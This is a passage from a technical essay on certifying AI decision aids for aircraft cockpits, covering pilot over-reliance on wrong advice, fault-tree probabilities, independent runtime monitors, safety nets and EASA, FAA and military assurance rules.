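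In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers reassess their assumptions about pilots' responses with every possible alert included, develop better methods for validating those assumptions, and write the methods into its regulations and guidance. The FAA's 2024 circular partly addresses these recommendations by putting more emphasis on slow or missing responses, but it still allows full credit for pilots' responses. Testing with every alert would also do little to address wrong advice from a decision aid, because the crew may receive no alert.

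### How often, and would a higher level have helped?

Halifax is enough to disprove the idea that information can't cause a fatal accident as long as the pilot is free to reject it. It is much harder to say how often this happens. The ATSB and a French research group each studied errors in take-off figures, and their work indicated at least one serious event a year worldwide. If airlines flew about 30 million hours a year over the period, a rough assumption, the rate would be

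1 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

That rate is within the target for a hazardous failure condition but about 30 times too high for a catastrophic one. The comparison is loose, because most of the events were not catastrophic and the targets do not cover typing errors. The true rate may be higher, since the studies included only events that someone had reported or investigated.

The count also does not show that laptops made matters worse. In 2001, a 747 crew at Anchorage reused the performance cards from their previous landing and did not account for about 45 tonnes of added fuel, and the tail struck the runway on take-off. Nobody has counted how many such mistakes the laptops prevented.

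The accidents provide little evidence that a higher assurance level would have prevented them. At Melbourne the software calculated correctly from a mistyped weight. At Halifax it overwrote the weight as it was designed to, and more thorough testing of the code would have confirmed that it did so. Similar errors have also occurred with installed equipment. In 2003, a crew at Auckland entered a weight 100 tonnes too low into their 747's flight management system. The resulting speeds were too low, and the tail struck the runway. Development assurance also covers whether the requirements are right, so a more rigorous process might have led someone to question the overwriting feature at Halifax, but the investigation can't show that it would have.

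A higher severity class could have helped by changing the design. A wrong thrust setting from a laptop and misleading indications on several engines can both send an aircraft off the runway. The FAA rates those indications as catastrophic, yet it limits Type B applications like the laptop's to minor effects. If engineers had started from the possible crash, they would have had a strong reason to require an automatic comparison between the weight entered in the laptop and the weight in the aircraft's own computer. At Melbourne, the aircraft's computer held the correct weight throughout, but the laptop had no data connection to it.

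## How much protection do a checking pilot and an independent monitor give?

An accident caused by wrong advice takes three steps. The aid recommends something dangerous, the pilot acts on it, and the aircraft does not recover. Multiplying the three figures gives the accident rate:

accidents per flight hour = *p* × *a* × *c*

Here *p* is the rate of dangerously wrong advice per flight hour, *a* is the chance that the pilot acts on it, and *c* is the chance that acting on it destroys the aircraft.

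For the diversion aid, *p* is 10⁻⁵, the earlier figure based on one diversion in 1,000 flight hours and one dangerous recommendation in 100. The value of *c* is 0.1, so nine in ten crews who head for the wrong airfield still land safely. A vigilant pilot follows one dangerous recommendation in 100, and a relying pilot follows half of them. All these values are illustrative. The last column uses the fleet from the Concorde discussion, which flies 90 million hours in its lifetime.

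| Pilot | *a* | Accidents per flight hour | Compared with the catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ | Crashes over the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times too high | About 1 |
| Relying | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 times too high | 45 |

Much of the dispute about decision aids is over which row to use, but the aid misses the target in both.

Suppose engineers class wrong advice as minor because the pilot will catch it, even though following it would be hazardous. The tolerated rate of wrong advice then rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ per hour. To keep dangerous diversions within the 10⁻⁷ limit for hazardous failures, pilots could follow no more than one wrong recommendation in 10,000. In the experiments that counted how often pilots followed wrong recommendations, they followed at least four in ten.

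### A more reliable aid gets less checking

Suppose the developer makes the aid ten times more reliable, so that *p* falls to 10⁻⁶. If vigilant pilots stay vigilant, the accident rate falls to 10⁻⁹ and meets the target. If they come to trust the improved aid and follow half of its errors, the rate becomes

10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

which is five times worse than before the improvement. Engineers therefore can't take *p* from the new version of an aid and *a* from a trial of the old one.

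The damage has a limit, because *a* cannot exceed 1. A developer who assumes that crews follow every recommendation needs *p* to be 10⁻⁸, or one dangerous recommendation in 100,000. That requirement is severe, but it remains sufficient however complacent crews become.

It is less clear how closely pilots' trust follows an aid's true reliability. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled a specialist who reads breast X-rays with a program that marks suspicious features. They thought readers might pay less attention as the program improved, but noted that it so rarely misses a cancer that readers may never notice the improvement. Similarly, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would divert less than once a year and receive a dangerous recommendation about once in 125 years. Reputation, training and a run of good advice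 would shape that pilot's trust much more than the error rate, so crews might rely on a mediocre aid as heavily as on an excellent one.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose nine in ten diversions are easy, and the aid makes all its errors in the hard tenth, at night or in fast-changing weather. In the model, pilots would follow 1% of wrong recommendations in easy diversions and 50% in hard ones. If a trial planted errors evenly across all diversions, pilots would follow about 6% of them. In service they would follow 50%, because the aid would make errors only in hard diversions, where pilots are worst at catching them.

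For the same reason, it matters which errors a developer fixes. In an example with invented but realistic figures, Strigini and colleagues calculated that reader and program together would miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the program's failures tenfold on the easy cases, which made up 90% of the total, lowered the miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%.

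### When the check shares the fault

Suppose a faulty sensor reports 3,800 kg of fuel when the tanks hold 3,000 kg, so the aid recommends an airfield that the aircraft can't safely reach. The pilot properly checks the recommendation against the fuel gauge, but the gauge uses the same sensor, so the two agree and the check doesn't reveal the error.

If such faults cause one in ten dangerous recommendations, and the vigilant pilot follows all of those and 1% of the rest, the overall value of *a* is

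0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The pilot's miss rate is now about 11% instead of 1%, although the pilot is as careful as before. Subtracting the fuel burned from the fuel loaded would be a better check if it used different sensors. If following the advice would be catastrophic, the shared sensor also breaks the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rarely the sensor fails.

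Engineers in other industries defend against shared faults by building the same protection in different ways, which they call diversity. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) calls diversity the primary means of dealing with common-cause failures in nuclear plants' digital controls, but warns that it adds complexity and errors and may not cover every cause.

People and software can also miss the same problem when every sensor works. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) tested a diversion aid on 32 professional pilots in a simulator, with eight pilots using each of four versions. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without considering that many other flights would divert there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only what its table displayed, and there was no time pressure.

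One pilot in eight chose Hanover without thinking about traffic when they had no AI support, compared with six in eight when the aid gave recommendations. Pilots who asked for the airline's preference were told Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, which could seem to confirm the aid's choice. Air traffic control was the useful check because it knew that Hanover was filling up.

### Why some fault trees treat software as certain to fail

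A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. Any one of the events at an OR gate is enough, while all the events at an AND gate must happen. If the events at an AND gate are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities. The US Defense Department's *Joint SW Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) describes adding safety measures as turning OR gates into AND gates. A pilot's check does this, because an accident then requires the aid to give wrong advice and the pilot to miss the error.

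The tree also needs a probability that the software is wrong. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, quotes the handbook's rule that this probability must be 1 unless analysis or assurance supports a lower figure. Developers usually write software for one application, so it lacks the failure history that engineers use for hardware. Setting the probability to 1 is a cautious way to find out what else would prevent an accident, and doesn't mean anyone expects the software to fail every time.

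In one of Smith's trees, the software fails to display important information and the operator fails to act. The software failure has a probability of 1 and the operator failure 10⁻³, so the result of 10⁻³ depends entirely on the operator's figure, which is a nominal assumption. Using the 0.5 for a relying pilot instead would make the result 500 times higher. The handbook also lists "software-influenced pilot error" separately from a pilot's own mistakes, so a general rate for human slips is a poor guide to how often pilots accept a wrong recommendation.

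Guessing a lower probability of software failure can make a design look much safer than it is. In a fictitious weapon launcher that Smith analysed, the probability of an accidental launch was about 10⁻⁶ when the probability of software failure was set to 1. Setting it to 0.1 reduced the result to about 4 × 10⁻¹², more than 250,000 times lower. This is probably because the tree multiplies the probabilities of several software failures as if they were independent, although a single design mistake could cause them all.

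An assurance level is not a failure rate, so developing the diversion aid to level B doesn't give a value for *p*. A rate can't be converted into an assurance level either. A pilot who catches 99% of errors cuts the accident rate a hundredfold, which equals the gap between two neighbouring severity classes, but the software contains as many mistakes as before.

An hourly probability target is also less demanding when the function is needed less often. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) contrasts the 10⁻⁹ per hour required of fly-by-wire controls with the often modest targets for safety systems that act only when danger arises. The diversion aid is closer to those safety systems, because crews use it once in 1,000 hours. At that rate of use, a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows one dangerous error in 100,000 uses. Developers of a learned model could at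 least try to measure that error rate by testing.

### How could a manufacturer earn pilot credit?

A manufacturer could measure *a* by giving pilots wrong recommendations and counting how many they follow. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for testing the aid also applies to pilots. If they follow wrong recommendations at a true rate *a*, the chance that they follow none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *a* is about 3/*n*. If they follow none, the test therefore rules out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

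| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Accident rate for the diversion aid at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | About 300 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Above 0.1% | About 3,000 | 10⁻⁹ |

A single miss would raise the first requirement from about 300 trials to about 470.

In the Hanover experiment, Zhang's team paid each pilot €150 for a session of about 90 minutes. At that rate, with one trial per pilot, 300 trials would take 450 hours and cost €45,000 in fees, while 3,000 would take 4,500 hours and cost €450,000. Using two-pilot crews and a full airline simulator would cost far more. A large manufacturer could probably afford the smaller test, but the larger one would need thousands of pilots who had not heard about the planted errors.

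The trials would also have to cover the kinds of error the aid makes in service. If 300 pilots notice the same closed runway, that is good evidence that pilots catch closed runways, but little evidence that they would notice an old wind forecast. Strigini and colleagues describe a related problem in medicine. Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer, but trials include a much higher proportion of cancer cases so that they finish in a reasonable time, and this may change how the people reading the scans behave. Over the years, users may also become more complacent, or better at spotting the machine's failures.

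Data from service would avoid some of these problems but accumulate slowly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3 million hours a year would receive about 30 dangerous recommendations in that time, so collecting 300 would take about ten years. Airlines would also have to record the dangerous recommendations that crews rejected, because these leave no accident or incident to investigate.

### Checking feasibility by computer

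A second program could check each recommendation before the crew sees it. It could recalculate the fuel that would remain on landing using the wind measured in flight, look for closures and confirm that the runway is long enough, all without needing to know which airfield is best. If the airfield failed any of these tests, the aid would withhold the recommendation. Such a program consists of ordinary rules, so engineers could develop and test it by established methods.

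Alves and colleagues propose a broader version that monitors the whole aircraft, including the pilot's actions, against models of safe flight. One reason is that a function produced by machine learning may have no conventional requirements for a monitor to check. They express the remaining risk as

risk ≤ *c*₁ × *F* × *M*₁ + *c*₂ × *M*₂,

where *F* is the probability that the pilot and automation together let the aircraft become unsafe, *M*₁ is the chance that the monitor misses this, and *M*₂ is the probability of a false alarm. The terms *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two kinds of failure.

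They suggest that *M*₁ should be at most 0.1, a figure they say is arbitrary. Being 90% confident that the monitor is perfect would justify that figure, even if an imperfect monitor missed everything. False alarms should occur no more than about once per aircraft per year, or pilots may stop heeding real warnings. They call this combination demanding because a more cautious monitor is also likely to raise more false alarms.

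For the diversion aid, a monitor that misses one error in ten would cut the relying pilot's accident rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is still 50 times the target of 10⁻⁹. To meet the target, the monitor could miss no more than one error in 500. To show that it does, it would have to catch every error in a test of about 1,500 varied wrong recommendations. That would be a large test for pilots, who might also become suspicious or complacent during it, but a program can process the cases automatically.

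The monitor would catch only problems its rules cover. One that checked fuel, weather and runways would have approved Hanover. The monitor must also not share faults with the aid, so Alves and colleagues want it to be physically separate and different in design. The FAA sets a similar standard for warnings. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a failed warning must be extremely improbable.

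*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that detecting a problem is useless once it is too late to intervene safely. It lists stale information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts among the ways monitors fail. In the earlier example, the crew had eight minutes to turn back from the wrong airfield, so a monitor that refreshed the weather every ten minutes might warn them too late.

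Once the monitor rejects a recommendation, the crew needs an alternative. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a common arrangement, called runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches control from an AI system to a simpler trusted one. For a diversion aid, the simpler system could be a list of airfields sorted by flight time. But if the monitor rejected the recommendation because the wind data had failed, flight times calculated from the same data would also be wrong.

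### Safety nets

A safety net, in the technical sense, is a stored list of a neural network's known mistakes with the correct answer for each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes two built for simplified versions of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that is too large for current avionics computers. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

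The researchers ran their networks on every table entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network erred. In use, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it. The networks alone were right for 99.65% of entries in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With these lists as safety nets, both systems matched their tables completely and were small enough for current hardware.

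The guarantee covers only the situations in the table. Real encounters fall between them, so the system rounds each one to the nearest entry, and nobody has shown that the rounded answer is always right. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. If the table is wrong or a sensor reports a false position, the safety net reproduces the error.

A diversion aid could use a safety net for narrow calculations, such as landing distance for a given weight, wind and runway condition, but not for the whole recommendation, because nobody has a table of correct airfields for every combination of weather, traffic, closures and fuel.

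### Declining to answer

Developers can also design an aid to abstain from recommending anything outside the conditions in which they tested it. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a monitor should classify each condition as established, violated or unknown, and treat a condition as unknown when the evidence for it is missing or stale. Under such a rule, an old wind forecast would stop the diversion aid from recommending an airfield, even if nothing showed that the forecast was wrong.

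If abstention removed four-fifths of dangerous recommendations, *p* would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the relying pilot's accident rate to 10⁻⁷. Abstention would not help with errors in familiar conditions, or with a problem that nobody thought to measure, such as the traffic at Hanover. The aid would also tend to abstain in unusual diversions, which are probably the ones where crews most want help. And crews who know that the aid abstains when in doubt may trust its remaining recommendations more.

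### Asking for the pilot's choice first

The storm experiment is a reason to have crews name an airfield before they see the aid's choice. Strigini and colleagues thought readers would be better protected from bias if they examined the X-rays before seeing the aid's output, but doubted that readers would always do this.

The Hanover experiment offers some support for having pilots think for themselves before they use a recommendation. Three of the eight pilots who received recommendations ignored them at first and thought for themselves. Two of these three considered the traffic, and none of the other five did. The pilots chose their own approach, so the more careful ones may simply have been more likely to think first. Some pilots suggested hiding recommendations until the crew had decided, which Zhang's team did not test. One compared this with a captain who keeps quiet so that the first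 officer will give an independent opinion.

Removing the recommendation may not be enough. Another version of the aid only highlighted possible problems at each airfield, and four of the eight pilots who used it still chose Hanover without considering traffic. The aid marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and elsewhere in red, which drew some pilots towards Hanover even though they knew the wet runways were not a problem.

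Asking pilots first can at best restore the judgement they would have used without the aid. One in eight unaided pilots also overlooked the traffic, which is far more than one in 100, although the sample is tiny. Asking first also wouldn't help when a faulty fuel sensor misleads both the pilot and the aid.

### Can these measures justify a lower class?

Together, the measures might achieve what none of them could alone. Suppose abstention removes four-fifths of dangerous recommendations and the monitor misses only one in 100 of the rest. With a relying pilot, the accident rate is

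10⁻⁵ × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹.

The aid now meets the catastrophic target even though the pilot follows half of the wrong recommendations that get through. But this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one dangerous recommendation in 20 came from a false weather report that passed both automatic checks, those cases alone would produce

10⁻⁵ × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour,

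or 25 times the target. Finding shared inputs would therefore improve safety more than making the monitor's rules slightly better.

These measures make wrong advice rarer but don't make a fogbound airfield less dangerous, so undetected wrong advice should keep the same severity class. Most errors would instead lead the aid to withhold its recommendation, which the sample standard classes as minor. Engineers could then use ARP4754's options for independent parts to argue for a high assurance level for the simple monitor and a lower one for the learned model. The monitor would justify a low level better than the pilot's vigilance would, because engineers can test the monitor on thousands of wrong recommendations before the aid enters service.

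## How do civil aviation's AI rules treat advisory systems?

A monitor may justify a lower assurance level for the learned model in a diversion aid, but the regulator must also be willing to accept one. The main European guidance is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 of which was published in March 2024. For now, EASA will not accept learned models at the two highest assurance levels, whether they control the aircraft or only advise the pilot. The severity class of wrong advice can therefore determine whether an AI aid reaches the cockpit.

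The concept paper is not law, and EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The agency already applies the objectives to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

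### Two separate judgements

The AI level depends on who decides and who acts. At Level 1 the user does both, while at Level 2 the system can also choose and carry out actions under the user's oversight. The diversion aid belongs at Level 1B, which covers systems that help the user choose a decision or an action.

The safety assessment determines the assurance level in the usual way. The table compares two subjects of advice and two ways of dividing the work, and in each case the crew is assumed to follow a wrong output.

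| System | AI level | Effect of a wrong output | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a diversion airfield; the pilots enter the route | 1B | Hazardous | B |
| Chooses an airfield and enters the route; the pilots can cancel it | 2A | Hazardous | B |
| Recommends a cabin temperature; the crew sets it | 1B | Minor | D |
| Sets the cabin temperature; the crew can override it | 2A | Minor | D |

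A Level 1 system can therefore need more rigorous development than a Level 2 system.

The AI level and the assurance level both affect how much of EASA's guidance an applicant has to satisfy. The guidance has four blocks. The first is an analysis of the application, including its safety, security and ethics, and every applicant must do it in full. The other three cover assurance of the AI itself, human factors, and measures against any remaining risk, and their depth can vary with the two levels. For example, EASA expects a Level 2B system, but not a Level 1 aid, to share an understanding of the situation with the user and to adjust in real time who does what.

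Neither scale measures reliance directly. A recommendation is Level 1B whether pilots always check it or always follow it. Reliance can raise the assurance level only if engineers allow for it when they estimate the effect of wrong advice.

### Why the limit is level C

EASA applies its limits to the "AI/ML constituent", which is the part of a system that contains the learned model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. There are three limits:

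- If the model learned from labelled examples (supervised learning), the constituent may not include anything at level A or B.
- If it learned from unlabelled data (unsupervised learning), EASA will accept only level D.
- Applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items inside the constituent.

EASA says it will revisit the limits as it gains experience. It explains that few learned systems have operated under this guidance, and that nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

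The usual measures of how thoroughly software has been tested don't work on a neural network. At level B, DO-178C requires tests that take every decision in the code both ways. A neural network's code has few such decisions because it runs the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. That test would show almost nothing about whether the network gives good answers.

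EASA's substitute is learning assurance, in which the applicant shows that the training data represent the conditions of use and that the model performs well enough on cases not in those data. This appears workable at the lower levels. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted learned systems into conventional assurance up to level C for a few applications, such as reading runway signs, but that standard methods are insufficient above level C.

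### An incentive to rank advice lower

With conventional software, a higher severity class means more work. With a learned model, it can mean that the project ends.

| Class of wrong advice | Assurance level | Conventional software | Supervised model under Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | Some development assurance | Eligible |
| Major | C | More | Eligible |
| Hazardous | B | More again | Not eligible |
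| Catastrophic | A | Most | Not eligible |

If a manufacturer's engineers class wrong diversion advice as a hazardous failure, the manufacturer can't just spend more on development. It therefore has a strong reason to claim credit for the pilot catching the error and argue that the failure is only major.

Moving down by one class relaxes the probability target a hundredfold. To make up the difference, pilots could follow no more than one in 100 wrong recommendations, far fewer than they followed in the experiments.

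No published case appears to show a manufacturer lowering a class to get under the limit, and EASA can reject a classification it finds too generous. The limit also has some benefit, since a manufacturer might respond by writing the aid as a conventional program or narrowing its job until a wrong answer does little harm. But arguing about the pilot is cheaper than redesigning the product, so an assessor should check classifications most closely at the boundary between major and hazardous.

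### What can architecture change?

The manufacturer could also keep the hazardous class and try to give the learned model a lower level than the aid as a whole. If two independent parts must both go wrong to cause a hazardous failure, ARP4754 allows one part at level B and the other as low as D, or both at C. In the diversion aid, these parts would be the learned model and its monitor.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for the general principle that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the architecture should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard that checks the component's output.

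It is unclear how far EASA's third limit permits this. On a narrow reading, the limit only stops manufacturers from dividing up the constituent itself. For example, they could not use two neural networks to check each other and rate both lower. That would be sensible, because models often make the same mistakes. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. On this reading, the manufacturer could still develop the monitor to level B and the model to level C, because the monitor would be a conventional program outside the constituent.

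On a broad reading, the model must keep the level of the function it serves, regardless of the system around it. The diversion aid would then be ineligible even with a perfect monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues lean toward this reading, writing that a learned component gets no reduction "simply because" it is a subset of a larger system. A manufacturer with an independent monitor, however, would have a further reason to claim a reduction.

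The narrow reading fits better with the rest of the concept paper, which says that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and may need other measures to deal with the remaining risk. A manufacturer would be wise to settle the question with EASA before designing the aid.

A conventional program could instead screen the airfields before the learned model ranks them. Suppose 12 airfields are within range. The program, developed to level B, removes the seven that fail its tests for fuel, weather or runway length, and the model ranks the other five by convenience for the passengers and the airline. The aircraft can land at any of the five with its final reserve fuel unused, so the worst result of a ranking error is a poor choice among acceptable airfields. That could justify level D for the model without assuming that the pilot notices the error.

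This works only if the program's tests cover everything that makes an airfield unsafe. Tan distinguishes between whether a checker applies its written criteria correctly and whether those criteria capture what the engineers need. The tests in this example would miss a traffic problem like the one at Hanover. The arrangement also removes much of the reason for using AI, since the conventional program now does the part of the job that matters most for safety.

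### From guidance to European rules

EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation under project RMT.0742. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 2 as the basis for the work. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and sets general requirements for systems at Levels 1 and 2.

The proposal keeps both judgements. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it classifies AI systems by their authority and uses safety impact as "an additional criterion" for adjusting the assurance requirements. It also says it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. In the same article, the regulatory team at the training company CAE says the applicant's risk assessment would have to cover hazards specific to AI as well as ordinary failures.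 Those hazards should include a diversion aid recommending a fogbound airfield even though nothing has broken.

The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act, which takes a more cautious approach to advice than aviation rules usually do. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions. These duties apply to aircraft manufacturers only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

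How EASA treats over-reliance could greatly affect severity classes. If it treats unchecked acceptance of advice as foreseeable, engineers would have to consider what happens when a crew follows a wrong recommendation. But EASA slides from November 2025, published by ICAO, place over-reliance under human factors. A manufacturer might then address it through training and display design, and still claim full pilot credit in the hazard assessment. In that case, over-reliance would not affect the assurance level, even though the rules cover it.

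In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An assessor could ask the same of anyone claiming pilot credit for a decision aid. The paper also calls for assurance in proportion to reliance on the system.

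The pilots' association ECA told Halldale that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other system. It warned that a system might offer "made-up solutions" without alerting the user, a failure that hazard assessors call misleading information.

The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned to release that proposal in 2026 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). The second proposal will probably matter more than the first for a diversion aid, because it should connect the AI requirements to existing rules for aircraft and flight operations.

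### Credit for preventing accidents

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 systems and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge (EASA, 2026).

The most important change for decision aids may be an idea called net safety benefit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains that a system shown to make operations safer could have its assurance level lowered by one. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set floor.

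If the manufacturer could show that the diversion aid halves the number of dangerous diversions, as in the earlier example, and the board accepted that as a net benefit, the required level could fall from B to C. If EASA kept its 2024 limits, that one-level drop would make the otherwise ineligible aid eligible.

This is more honest than classing wrong advice as major, because the manufacturer would have to show that the aid prevents accidents instead of asserting that pilots catch its errors. Manufacturers with useful products would also have less incentive to claim pilot credit, because they would have another way to reach level C.

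The evidence is difficult to obtain before the aid enters service. The proposal allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data, normally without anyone acting on its output. The example fleet of 1,000 aircraft would provide about 3,000 diversions a year, so collecting the 30,000 cases needed for the hazardous target would take ten years. Showing that the aid does better than unaided crews would require far fewer cases.

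Shadow operations measure how often the aid is wrong, but they can't show how often pilots would follow its advice or stop looking for alternatives because of it. A board that relied on shadow data alone would have to assume that crews follow every recommendation. If the aid still showed a net benefit under that assumption, the case for it would be strong.

### The FAA starts with advice

The FAA works project by project. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and leaves detailed requirements for later. An applicant with an unusual design agrees on a method of compliance with the agency in a document called an issue paper. The FAA has no fixed cut-off like EASA's, so a manufacturer could propose a learned system at level B, but it would have no established method to follow.

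One of the roadmap's principles is to begin with simple, less critical applications and expand as confidence grows. Bezzecchi and colleagues give "DAL-D advisory functions" as an example of a starting point. Their main case is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, which uses a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm to suggest the best altitude for the flight. The FAA has approved an issue paper on how to show that the network complies. The issue paper covers the method, not the function's installation in any particular aircraft.

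Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the function is at level D "since it only provides recommendations with the pilot always in the loop". Critics of low assurance levels object to this reasoning. It would also put the diversion aid at level D, because that aid only makes recommendations to a pilot too.

Level D may still be right for the cruise function. A poor choice of altitude usually wastes fuel, air traffic control must normally approve a change of altitude, and the flight management computer shows the highest altitude the aircraft can safely reach. These facts could justify level D without relying on the pilot's judgement. The reason given for the level matters because this is an early project and other applicants will study it. If they conclude that advice belongs at level D, they may assign that level to advice that could do much more harm when it is wrong.

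The project was a good choice for a trial of new methods because Collins had to describe the network, the conditions in which it is meant to work, the training data and the test results, and the FAA could examine all of this with little danger to anyone. The network also had to meet the normal requirements, even though it was only one component of a larger piece of software.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that applicants should measure in a learned model. They include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the training data cover the valid inputs. These would help a manufacturer estimate how often the diversion aid gives dangerous advice, but none of the six concerns how often a pilot would follow that advice.

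### A shared standard, still in draft

The two agencies could eventually accept the same standard for learned systems, as they do for conventional software. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

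SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, explains that developers must still start with a functional hazard assessment and can't use the draft standard if the result is above level C. Otherwise, the effect of a failure determines which objectives they must meet. The first edition covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service.

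The draft sets the same upper limit for aircraft as EASA, but in air traffic management it also covers software assurance level 2, which EASA excluded in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for aircraft systems at levels A and B.

The first edition also leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE is covering in a separate report with the same target date. The split is practical because experts in training neural networks are rarely experts in cockpit behaviour. But a manufacturer could follow the standard fully and still develop a diversion aid to the wrong assurance level, if whoever assessed the hazards wrongly assumed that pilots would catch the aid's mistakes. Following the standard's learning process would not reveal the error, because the standard applies only after someone has set the level.

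The FAA instead objects that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the finished one. This is a fair objection for a decision aid, because an assessor cannot learn from even a well-documented training process how often the aid recommends a closed runway.

### Systems under review

The cockpit system closest to approval in 2025 was a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft and birds, and is meant to help pilots who fly alone. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA were reviewing both at level C and had completed two of four audits.

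The expected date for PilotEye's certification has slipped more than once. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and AIN later gave the end of that year. In October 2025, AOPA wrote that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In September 2026, Siff's *AI Comes to the Cockpit* included PilotEye among the products that companies were bringing to small aircraft, but neither regulator appears to have announced an approval.

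Level C is easier to defend for this system than it would be for the diversion aid. Suppose that a pilot alone misses four in ten aircraft on a collision course and the detector misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, the two together miss

0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%.

A pilot who comes to rely on the detector and stops looking out would miss 10%, which is worse than 4% but much better than 40%. These figures are invented, and haze or low sun could blind the camera and the pilot at the same time. But a detector that gives no alert leaves the pilot to look out as before, while a diversion aid can send a crew away from a safe airfield they would have chosen themselves.

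FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, resembles the diversion aid more closely. It was among ten finalists in a competition that EASA held at its AI conference in September 2026. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which describes a Level 1 system. Its assurance level would depend on the consequences of the crew accepting an unsafe option that the system had made look best.

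## How do military standards classify a tactical decision aid?

Civil engineers take the pilot into account when they estimate how severe a failure would be. US military engineers rate the worst accident that a software function could cause, then separately rate how much control the function has. They combine the two ratings to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs.

The method comes from *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E), a standard the US Department of Defense published in 2012. It covers every kind of military system, and manufacturers must follow it when a contract requires it.

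### Severity and control

The standard has four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could make someone miss a day or more of work, and a negligible one would not.

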